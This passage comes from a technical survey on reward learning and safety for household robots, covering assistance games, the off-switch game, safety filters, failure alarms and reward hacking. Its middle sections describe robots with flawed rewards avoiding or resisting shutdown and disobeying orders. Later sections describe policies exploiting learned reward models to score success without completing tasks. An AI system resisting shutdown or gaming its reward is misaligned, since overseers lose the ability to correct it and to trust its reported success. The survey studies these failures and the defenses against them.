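These networks output several trajectories, each with a probability. A common measure of their accuracy is the average distance between the actual trajectory and the closest prediction. This measure rewards variety but ignores the probabilities. In the walker example, a forecaster that always offers one path to the desk and one to the door gets a perfect score, even if it gives each 50 per cent. Waymo's benchmark also has a measure that takes the probabilities into account. Training, too, often corrects only the closest prediction each time. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) relates this winner-take-all training to fitting an ordinary mixture of bell curves.

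A planner needs those probabilities most where a mistake would change its plan. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) points out that two forecasts with equal scores can lead to very different decisions. If one forecast puts a pedestrian half a metre too far from the road and another puts them half a metre too close, the errors are the same size, but only the first might cause an accident.

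Inferred rewards survive in some of these systems as a component. Rehder, Wirth and colleagues (2017), in *Pedestrian Prediction by Planning using Deep Neural Networks*, had already built goal inference and planning into a single network. Pei and colleagues put a similar step inside a Transformer-based forecaster:

1. The network divides the scene into a grid and combines the map and the traffic into a description of each square.
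2. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives each square a reward for the vehicle in question.
3. The program samples many routes across the grid that a driver with this reward might take.
4. A second network turns the routes into detailed trajectories, groups them into a few and assigns each a probability.

Pei and colleagues report results competitive with the best existing methods on two standard driving datasets, with the clearest gain in the predicted probabilities. *GoIRL* (2025) also uses inverse reinforcement learning to predict several possible trajectories. The reward in such systems helps the network identify where a driver might be going, but the network still learns the details of the movement from data.

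A home robot, by contrast, will never have 570 hours of data on one family walking around their kitchen, and people move their furniture. DARKO worked with about 40 trips per building, which is closer to what a home robot could collect in its first weeks.

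## Acting safely while the objective is uncertain

Suppose the laptop is certain to be on the table, and the robot in the coffee example believes there is a 20 per cent chance that its owner is careful. The expected return is −1.4 for the direct path and −1.6 for the detour, so a robot that maximises expected return carries the cup over the laptop. If the owner is careful, the return is −3. Whether the robot takes that risk depends on its decision rule.

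### Three decision rules, and the value of asking

An *expected-value* rule picks the path with the highest average return. This is the same as planning with the average reward, here a penalty of 0.4 per second above the laptop, so the robot's uncertainty does not affect the choice. A *worst-case* rule picks the path whose lowest return under any candidate reward is highest. A *tail-risk* rule compares paths by the average of their worst returns, over a chosen share such as the worst 5 per cent.

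| Path | Expected return | Average of the worst 50% | Average of the worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −1.4 | −1.8 | −3 | −3 |
| Detour | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Choice | Direct | Detour | Detour | Detour |

The tail-risk and worst-case rules differ when the danger is unlikely. If the chance of a careful owner is only 1 per cent, the direct path's average over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is −1.4, so a robot using a tail-risk rule at that level takes the direct path. A robot using the worst-case rule would take the detour even if the chance were one in a million.

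The robot could also ask the owner. If the owner always answers correctly, the robot takes the detour 20 per cent of the time and the direct path otherwise, for an expected return of −1.12. This is a gain of 0.28, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption bothers the owner less than 0.28 metres of extra travel would. The gain is largest, at 0.42, when the chance of a careful owner is 30 per cent, because the two paths are then equally good on average.

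A noisier answer is worth less. If the robot asks the owner to compare the direct path with the detour, the answer is worth 0.26 at β = 5 but 0.05 at β = 1, where answers are noisier.

### When caution makes a robot useless

With the 2 points that both owners give a delivered cup included, the detour now returns 0.4 and standing still returns 0. If the robot also considers a one-in-a-thousand possibility that the owner would lose 5 points when the detour carries coffee over the tablecloth, the detour's worst case falls to −4.6, and a worst-case planner never delivers the coffee. A tail-risk planner that averages over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes does deliver it, because the detour still returns 0.3 by that measure. The more candidate rewards a robot considers, the more likely it is that every path is terrible under at least one of them.

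Worst-case planning also depends on the constant offset in each owner's returns, which no evidence can reveal. With the delivery points left out, adding 3 to all of the careful owner's returns doesn't change that owner's preferences. But it raises the direct path's worst case to −1 while the detour's stays at −1.6, so the robot switches to the direct path. To avoid this, the robot has to measure returns against a common reference, such as the best path for each owner or the result of standing still.

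### Treating a written reward as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward by hand has particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what its author wanted in those situations:

> P(written reward, if a given reward is the true one) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces where its author tested it)

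To interpret what an engineer left out of a reward, a robot needs a record of where the reward was tested. Suppose the engineer chose between a reward of minus the path length and the same reward with a laptop penalty of 2, and left the penalty out. Both versions produce the same trip on an empty table. If the engineer tested the reward only there, the omission is no evidence about whether they care about the laptop, and a robot that started at even odds stays at even odds. If they tested it with a laptop in the way, the probability that they care about it falls to 23 per cent at β = 1.

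The calculation requires a lot of computation because the robot has to work out what behaviour every reward the engineer could have written would have produced. A faster approximation treats the behaviour that the written reward produces in the tests as a set of demonstrations and applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The approximation uses a larger number of demonstrations when the engineer is assumed to be more reliable.

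The experiment used a grid world with a target, dirt, grass and lava. The simulated designer's training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, while each test map was 5 per cent lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally often crossed the lava. The training maps gave no evidence about whether lava was good or bad, so a robot that inferred the possible true rewards and planned for the worst of them mostly avoided it.

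The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and saw each square as 50 raw measurements. It worked much less well when a classifier labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the written reward scored those labels. The robot then had to find a reward on the raw measurements that would produce the same behaviour as planning from the labels, and work out how uncertain that reward was. In a test of reward hacking, two sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava, and the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

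Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot planning this way would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava, and they suggest asking the designer follow-up questions. *Inverse Reward Design* also assumes that the designer's mistakes follow a simple random pattern, an assumption the experiment did not test on real engineers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write a separate reward for each of several environments. The robot combines these into one reward. This approach reduced the designers' work and improved the robot's behaviour.

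### Assistance games

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot observes a person who acts as if the robot were not there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the person and the robot as partners in a two-player game, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. If the robot learns that its owner wants coffee, it fetches coffee for the owner but does not come to want coffee itself.

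In this game, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Making two staples earns the person 1.02, slightly more than the 1.00 from making one of each. But a robot that interprets two staples as a strong preference for staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of both, worth 50. The person therefore does better by making one of each, giving up 0.02 to avoid misleading the robot.

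The same thing happened in a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards. Demonstrations chosen to be informative gave the robot significantly better estimates than demonstrations that maximised reward. Experienced users may therefore deliberately depart from the noisily rational formula, which is a problem for a robot that uses it to interpret their demonstrations.

### The off switch

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when uncertainty about the objective removes this reason. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

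Suppose the direct path is the only one available. Including the delivery points, it returns +1 for the indifferent owner and −1 for the careful one, while switching off returns 0. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the owner is careful, acting at once has an expected return of 0.6. If the robot waits, an owner who always decides correctly will stop it exactly when it would do harm, so the expected return is 0.8.

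Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. As with asking a question, this is because free, correct information can't lower the expected return. The proof doesn't cover real owners, who make mistakes.

| How often the owner decides correctly | Expected return if the robot waits | Expected return if it acts at once |
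|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 73% (β = 1) | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The robot is 80 per cent sure that the direct path is fine, so it gains by waiting only if the owner is right more than 80 per cent of the time. If it were 99 per cent sure, the owner would have to be right more than 99 per cent of the time. The threshold equals the robot's confidence because the possible gain and loss are equal. Sometimes a robot should trust its own judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

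When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, the general condition is:

> advantage of waiting = variance of the value × average slope − |average value| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action when its value rises by one unit. The last term, which is subtracted, is what the robot would lose if the switch were pressed at random, as in a power cut. The robot therefore does better by waiting when it is unsure and the person can tell good actions from bad ones.

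Engineers can't make the robot as unsure as possible about the objective, because it then becomes bad at choosing what to propose. In simulations, this harmed its choices more when it had more actions to choose from.

The model also covers only one decision, and the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the owner another way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should, including that the robot knows everything the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

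### When the robot's model is wrong

These results assume that the robot has the right candidate rewards and the right model of the person. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what happens when either is wrong. Their robot receives orders, infers the person's reward from them, and takes the action that is best under the inferred reward. With a correct model, it eventually does better than a robot that obeys every order, because it can ignore the person's mistakes.

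A robot that infers what its owner wants can do worse than a fully obedient one if its model leaves out a feature the owner cares about. A robot that scores routes only by length never ranks a detour first, so it will disobey an order to take one, however often the owner repeats the order. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes earned less reward than a fully obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the fully obedient robot. An engineer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

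Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders whatever it infers, and for each one it checks whether a reward inferred from that order alone would have led it to obey. A robot with enough features should almost always find that it would have obeyed. If the robot often finds that it would have disobeyed, it keeps obeying. With ten trial orders, this test improved the returns of robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

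*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers programming errors that such a test could miss. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10 per cent of robots, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. A faulty robot prefers the risky option whatever it learns about the person, so orders can't change its choice. It also has no reason to obey a request to shut down.

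If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can stop a faulty robot in time, and the average return becomes 0.9 instead of negative. But if there is a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward made working robots shut themselves down for no reason. When the reward equaled the return the robot expected from continuing, the approach worked only if avoiding the switch reduced the robot's return.

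Carey concludes that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on one small, verified piece of code, not on the whole reward and prior being correct. That seems right, and an emergency stop that applies a robot arm's brakes without involving the planner comes close to this design. Uncertainty about the reward is still useful because it can make a robot wait or ask before anyone presses the stop button, but it protects only against mistakes that the robot's candidate rewards account for.

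### Solving larger games

Solving an assistance game means finding the best policies for both players, including everything they might teach or ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this reduces to a planning problem for one agent with hidden information, in which the robot needs to remember only its posterior, not the whole history. The reduced problem is much simpler, but still very hard to solve. The solution also assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their policies in advance.

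Researchers have tried several ways round this:

- *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work had handled around ten or fewer reward parameters in small grid worlds. It tackles a game with about 10^400 possible goals.
- *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the full game as still too slow to solve while a robot is running. It gives an exact solution for problems in which one step can settle the robot's uncertainty, as a single correct answer does in the coffee example.
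- *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game that the same two players repeat many times. Its efficient algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best joint policy's reward. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

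People who share a home may also want different things from the robot. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people with different preferences may mislead the robot to get their own way. Someone who mildly prefers the detour might act as if they strongly object to coffee near the laptop. People have less reason to exaggerate if doing so means choosing options they like less.

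### Protections that do not use the learned reward

Because the learned reward may be wrong, engineers can add protections that work separately from it. Each has a limited guarantee.

| Protection | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint inferred from demonstrations | The planner rejects every plan that it predicts will break the rule | The forecast is right, and the rule is the one the demonstrator followed |
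| Reachability-based safety filter | From any state marked safe, the robot can keep avoiding failure | The model of motion and the definition of failure are both correct |
| Alarm with a calibrated threshold | At most a chosen share of successful attempts sets off the alarm | New attempts come from the same conditions as the calibration attempts |

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

A *constraint* forbids some behaviour outright, whereas a robot may still choose penalised behaviour if avoiding it would require a long enough detour. DROPJ gave safety extra weight within the learned reward, but a constraint handles safety separately from the reward.

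To infer a rule that forbids some behaviour, the robot assumes it knows the rest of the reward and looks for behaviour that appears in the demonstrations less often than that reward predicts. At β = 1, an owner who doesn't mind the robot passing over the laptop takes the detour 30.6 per cent of the time. If a rule forbids passing over the laptop, that rises to 69.1 per cent. Each demonstrated detour therefore multiplies the odds that such a rule exists by about 2.3. If the odds start even, three detours raise the probability to 92 per cent.

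If a single demonstration passed over the laptop, the robot would rule the constraint out completely, even if the owner's hand had slipped, so a practical method has to allow for errors. Constraints are also as ambiguous as rewards, so the robot still needs demonstrations with the laptop in different places. If the only way across the table is over the laptop, the robot won't do the task, which may not be what the owner wants.

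### Safety filters

A *safety filter* lets the planner act freely until its actions are about to make a failure unavoidable. Suppose the arm is moving towards the laptop at 0.2 metres per second and can brake at 0.2 metres per second squared, but can't swerve. It needs 10 centimetres to stop, so if the cup is 5 centimetres from the laptop, failure is already unavoidable.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds all such states. An engineer defines a safety margin that is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures. The method then computes:

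> V(state) = the smaller of the state's own margin and the highest V(next state) that any action can reach

If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. When V gets close to zero, the filter replaces the planner's action with the one that keeps V highest.

The classical method needs equations for the robot's motion and a formula for failure, and nobody has these for spilled liquid or a toppling stack. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the equations with a world model and the formula with a classifier trained on images labelled safe or unsafe. The filter learns V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so it can practise without causing real spills.

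The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6 per cent compared with a policy that copied demonstrations. On a real robot arm, it let people steer the gripper freely as they picked up an open bag of sweets, and corrected movements that would have spilled them. But Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly solved filter could assure safety only relative to its training data. If the world model wrongly predicts that a fast turn won't spill the coffee, the filter will allow the turn.

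Users may also want to change the rule. *AnySafe* (2025) lets them specify what to avoid with an image, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates filters that take the rule as a sentence. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses simple geometry instead, fitting ellipsoids around the gripper and the objects. It changes the policy's action as little as possible to keep the ellipsoids apart and makes an emergency stop if no action can do so, which prevents collisions but not spills.

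*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested how good a world model has to be for this work. On one group of tasks in LIBERO, a vision-language-action model succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts, but 70.5 per cent were free of violations such as knocking other objects or tilting a carried one too far. Bolla's filter simulated the robot's next movement and, if it looked unsafe, tried 15 alternatives and then two fallback motions that lift the arm. With an exact copy of the simulator as its world model, the filter raised the share of violation-free attempts to 94 per cent, but task success fell to 83 per cent.

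Learned models were much worse at choosing a safe movement than at recognising a dangerous situation. When given one dangerous and one safe case from different moments, the best learned critics identified the dangerous one 86 per cent of the time. A critic that never saw the proposed movement did just as well, so this score mostly reflects the ability to recognise dangerous situations. When the safe and unsafe movements started from the same state, the critics that saw them were right only 55 to 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

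Even a median position error of about 3 millimetres removed 70 per cent of the safety gain on one group of tasks and 34 per cent on another. In over 40 per cent of the cases where the first movement was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives from the same policy was safe, so a filter needs a fallback that doesn't come from the policy. The exact filter took 5 to 8 seconds to respond to an unsafe movement, which is far too slow for a robot that makes a new decision every quarter of a second.

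Bolla's critics learned from one policy's data, which had few examples of safe and unsafe movements from the same state, so better data may help. Nakamura and colleagues' filter also has to choose between actions in a single state, so passing Bolla's test is a sensible requirement for it.

### Failure alarms

An alarm's task is simpler than a filter's because it only has to detect that an attempt is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) describes an alarm for vision-language-action models. A small network, trained on attempts labelled as successes or failures, turns the policy's internal activity into a failure score at each moment. This adds less than a millisecond per decision. But engineers have to refit such an alarm for each new policy, as *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* notes.

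The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*. In the simplest version of this method, an engineer records the highest failure score in each of 19 successful attempts and sets the threshold at the highest of the 19. If a twentieth attempt succeeds under the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. SAFE uses a version whose threshold changes during the attempt, because scores normally change as a task goes on.

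This guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, so an alarm that never sounds would satisfy it. How many failures SAFE catches has to be measured by experiment. In simulation, on tasks left out of its training, it scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the best alternative. It also had the best results on a real arm, in tests drawn from 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each. The guarantee may not hold on new tasks, because the calibration attempts came from familiar ones.

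In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under larger changes, such as clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. Their method adds attempts recorded under deliberately altered conditions to the training and calibration data. The table gives F1 scores for detecting failures, averaged over a range of thresholds.

| Policy | Always sounding the alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
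|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

An alarm that always sounds would make the robot useless, but it scores well because more than half of the attempts in most of these tests failed. It outscored SAFE on both real-arm tests and SAFECAST on one of them. Anyone who moves a robot to a new kitchen should therefore recalibrate its alarm there. The alarm can still be trained in simulation. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that an alarm trained in simulation and calibrated on real attempts outperformed one trained on real attempts.

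## Improving with experience on the robot

A deployed robot records its own attempts, including failures that nobody would have thought to stage. Engineers can use these records to improve both the policy and the reward model:

1. The robot attempts the task and records video and actions.
2. The reward model scores the attempts, and a person judges some of them without seeing the scores.
3. Training changes the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.
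4. Engineers look for attempts where the person and the score disagree.
5. They retrain the reward model on the person's judgements, rescore the stored attempts and start again.

Skipping the last two steps leaves the reward model frozen while the policy moves away from the behaviour the reward model was trained on. The steps are easy to skip because scores usually rise without them.

### Three ways to use a score

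The simplest use is *filtering*, in which engineers keep the high-scoring attempts and train the policy to copy them. This discards the failures and treats every action in a good attempt as good.

*Weighting* gives some actions more influence on training than others, based on each action's *advantage*, which is how much better things go after it than they usually do from that situation. Suppose a careful owner's robot takes the direct path on half its trips, with a return of −3, and the detour on the other half, with a return of −1.6. The average return is −2.3, so the advantages are −0.7 and +0.7. If each trip gets a weight of exp(advantage), the detour gets 80 per cent of the total weight, and the new policy will take it on about 80 per cent of trips.

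In *full reinforcement learning*, the policy also tries new actions and keeps those that score well. If the robot had only ever taken the direct path and the long detour, filtering could at best teach it to take the long detour every time. By trying variations, it could discover the ordinary detour, but it could also discover a path that the reward model overrates.

| Use of the score | Attempts needed | Effect of a scoring error |
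|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Enough good ones to copy | Some bad attempts enter the training data |
| Weighting | Good and bad ones, from any policy | Training favours some of the wrong actions |
| Full reinforcement learning | Many new ones from the current policy | The policy can find the error and repeat it |

Filtering and weighting become more like reinforcement learning when engineers repeat them, because each new policy produces the next round's data. Wu and colleagues used full reinforcement learning in simulation, where attempts are easy to run, and weighted copying on their real robots.

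### RECAP: turning advantage into a label

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe RECAP, a training recipe from the company Physical Intelligence. The paper is named after the vision-language-action model they trained with RECAP.

1. *Attempt the task.* A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. *Fit a value function.* Every time step costs 1 point, and a failure costs a large extra amount. A network learns to predict the total from each moment to the end. In a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps left.
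3. *Compute each action's advantage.* This is the reward over the next few steps, plus the value after them, minus the value now.
4. *Turn the advantage into a label.* Actions above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
5. *Train the policy on everything.* The policy learns to produce the recorded action given the camera images, the instruction and the label. When the robot works, it always receives the positive label.

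Suppose the value function predicts that an espresso will take another 60 seconds, and 5 seconds later it predicts another 50. The advantage, in seconds, is −5 − 50 + 60 = +5. If the robot had fumbled the cup and the prediction had risen to 90, the advantage would have been −35.

The labels let the policy learn from bad actions without imitating them, whereas weighted copying largely ignores bad actions. Using the same data, RECAP folded far more T-shirts and shorts per hour than weighted copying or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

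The other tasks were making a double espresso, folding button-up shirts and assembling cardboard boxes. Practice more than doubled the number of espressos made and button-up shirts folded per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations of each task. The success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except folding button-up shirts. In a separate demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

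Progress was not always steady. On box assembly, each round of practice used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human interventions. Boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the starting level after the second.

RECAP rewards only success and speed, so in the coffee example, practice would teach the robot to take the quicker path over the laptop unless people labelled those trips as failures. A stricter test suggests such labels would work. Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up, starting from a position where the policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

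People still have to label the attempts and reset the scene. This takes a lot of work, but the labeling gives some protection against reward hacking, because a person decides whether each attempt succeeded, even though the value function's estimate may be wrong at some moments.

### Taking over while the robot practises

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies full reinforcement learning to real arms. In its system, HIL-SERL, a classifier trained for each task gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. A human operator provides 20 to 30 demonstrations, then supervises the practice and takes over when the arm needs help. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from practice.

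After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the policies succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks, which included fitting a timing belt with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. On average, they succeeded twice as often as policies trained to imitate the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast. HIL-SERL produces a separate policy for each task, so its classifier only has to recognise one result in one workplace, which is much easier than judging any task from a sentence describing it. The operator is also likely to notice if the arm learns to get a success label without doing the task.

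A later method limits how far the policy can move from what people do. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, train a network to recognise actions similar to those people took in similar situations. Among these actions, the policy can choose whichever has the highest estimated value. For any other action, the method replaces the estimate with:

> value = value of a reference action − (cost of one step + squared distance from the reference action)

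An unfamiliar action therefore can't look better than the reference action just because its value estimate is wrong. On five real tasks, ReF-HIL reached 90 per cent success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice and finished between 91.7 and 100 per cent. It learned more efficiently overall than HIL-SERL and had higher success rates.

### Calling a person only when progress stops

Watching every attempt is impractical for anyone with many robots. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use Robometer's progress scores to decide when to call a person. The robot calls in two situations:

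- *Progress drops.* Over the last 75 scores, progress has fallen almost steadily (a rank correlation with time below −0.9) and by at least 0.05.
- *Progress stalls.* Over the last 225 scores, progress shows no upward trend (a correlation below 0).

The person then finishes the attempt, and the policy learns to copy what they did. The table shows success rates on a real arm after two rounds of this process, with 20 trials for each rate. The other two methods compared call a person when the policy seems uncertain or the situation seems new or risky.

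| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Putting a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Moving bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Emptying a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 49% | 64% | 53% | 55% |

Each average comes from only 80 trials, so the 9-point lead over Diff-DAgger could be chance. The same settings, chosen in simulation, worked on all four real tasks, which is a stronger result.

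*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* found that moment-to-moment scores track elapsed time in an attempt more closely than what the robot has achieved. Reward-DAgger can still work because it uses trends over many scores and needs only one alarm anywhere in a failed attempt. The policy also learns by copying people instead of maximising the score, so training doesn't reward it for exploiting scoring errors.

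The robot can still fail to call when it should. If it opens the wrong drawer and the score keeps rising, neither rule will trigger. It may also repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before calling, or call too late, after the coffee has spilled.

### When the score rises and success does not

Reward hacking is the main danger when a policy trains against a learned reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a case in which a vision-language model scored a robot's attempts to assemble a nut. The scores rose during training, but the robot never completed the task because the model kept marking it as complete too early.

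In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, most of them simulated. The robots started with random movements, and their only reward was a model's judgement of their progress. They reached at least 50 per cent success on 24 tasks when the judge was SOLE-R1, a model built for this purpose, compared with 7 when it was GPT-5.

When policies trained with GPT-5 or Gemini failed at a task, they had usually still learned to get high scores from the model. Both models sometimes scored a hidden object as if it had been lifted, or a nearby gripper as if it had grasped the object. In a review of failures, rewarding success that hadn't happened was the main error in 42 per cent of cases for GPT-5 and 9 per cent for SOLE-R1. When policies trained with SOLE-R1 failed, it was more often because its scores were too flat or noisy to learn from.

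SOLE-R1 describes what has changed in the scene before it gives each score, and its training videos include attempts with random mistakes. A version trained only on expert videos, some with sections played backwards, was much easier to exploit. This supports Tian and colleagues' argument for collecting bad behaviour, and suggests that reversed videos are a poor substitute.

Reward hacking may also take time to appear. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), which studied software agents rather than robots, reported none within its training budget, but a longer run might have revealed some.

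Comparing the model's scores with success judged by people separates the main cases.

| Model's score | Success judged by people | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Does not rise | Reward hacking |
| Does not rise | Does not rise | The score gives too little guidance |
| Rises | Rises | The reward is helping, but some kinds of failure may be rising too |

### Success and failure rising together

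In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the last of these problems. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open, then tested the resulting policies on a real arm. In a "wrong drawer" failure, the robot opened the upper drawer further and did not complete the task.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
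|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| True task completion | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Someone who checked only the success rate would have approved the policy trained with Robometer. The usual accuracy check would also have missed how often wrong-drawer failures scored as high as successes. A random success outscored a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but it outscored a random wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time. The overall figure was higher because most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise.

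The explanation uses the same exponential as the noisily rational formula. If training rewards high scores but penalises large changes to the policy, the ideal result gives each attempt a new probability:

> new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

Here k sets how strongly training favors high-scoring attempts. The average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. The table's figures come from the formula, calculated as if every attempt got the average score for its type.

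| Outcome | At the start | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 23% | 31% |
| Other failure | 69% | 47% | 27% |

Both successes and wrong-drawer failures replace the low-scoring failures. This happens even though the reward model ranks successes slightly higher.

The same reasoning gives engineers a check to use before training. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes and score every attempt. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check was right in all nine studies in *CriticHack*, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. In one arrangement of a cube-stacking task, it predicted an increase, and the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent. In two other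 arrangements, it predicted no increase, and training eliminated the error.

### What helps against reward hacking

*Refreshed labels* correct the reward model where the current policy exploits it. After each round, people can judge a sample of the highest-scoring attempts. If the robot chose the wrong object in one in ten of the highest-scoring attempts, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such failure. Engineers then add the judgements to the training data and rescore the old attempts. The tests by Christiano, Tien and their colleagues showed that refreshing labels helps on some tasks but not others.

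*Ensembles* combine several reward models and treat a high score as less reliable when the models disagree, so they can't detect an error that all the models share. RoboReward's larger model gave both successes and wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts, so combining it with Robometer probably wouldn't have solved the drawer problem.

Limits on policy change keep the robot near behaviour that the reward model has seen, but in *CriticHack* they only slowed the problem. Wrong-drawer failures increased continually as the policy moved away from its starting point, so there was no safe distance.

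*Independent success checks* use evidence that the reward model doesn't use, such as a person's judgement or a sensor on the drawer. If engineers also train the policy on that evidence, it may learn to pass the check without doing the task, so they should keep a separate check for evaluation only.

*CriticHack* also proposes a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original position, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. The upper drawer then appears untouched, so opening it earns no reward. In simulation, policies trained this way matched those trained on true task completion, and on the real arm they opened the wrong drawer in 11 per cent of trials instead of 24. But the fix hides side effects. If the coffee robot knocked the laptop across the table, the program would put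 the laptop back before scoring, so damage needs a separate penalty.

### Correcting a reward that is already known

Engineers who find a fault in a reward don't have to learn a new one from scratch. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, from Nick Rhinehart's group in Toronto, learn a correction to a reward they already have:

> reward = known reward + learned correction

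The known reward can come from an engineer, a language model or inverse reinforcement learning, and it stays fixed. A small network learns the correction from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss. In the coffee example, the known reward could be the negative of the path length. The network would then only have to learn the penalty for time spent above the laptop.

Keeping the known reward fixed is more stable than retraining it. On a simulated button-pressing task, a reward learned from demonstrations led to 20 per cent success when it was retrained on comparisons and 100 per cent when it was kept fixed and given a separate correction. A hand-written known reward also made learning less sensitive to wrong answers. When 10 per cent of the answers were wrong, success was 99 per cent with the known reward and 16 per cent without it. When 15 per cent were wrong, success fell to 46 per cent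 with it and 2 per cent without it.

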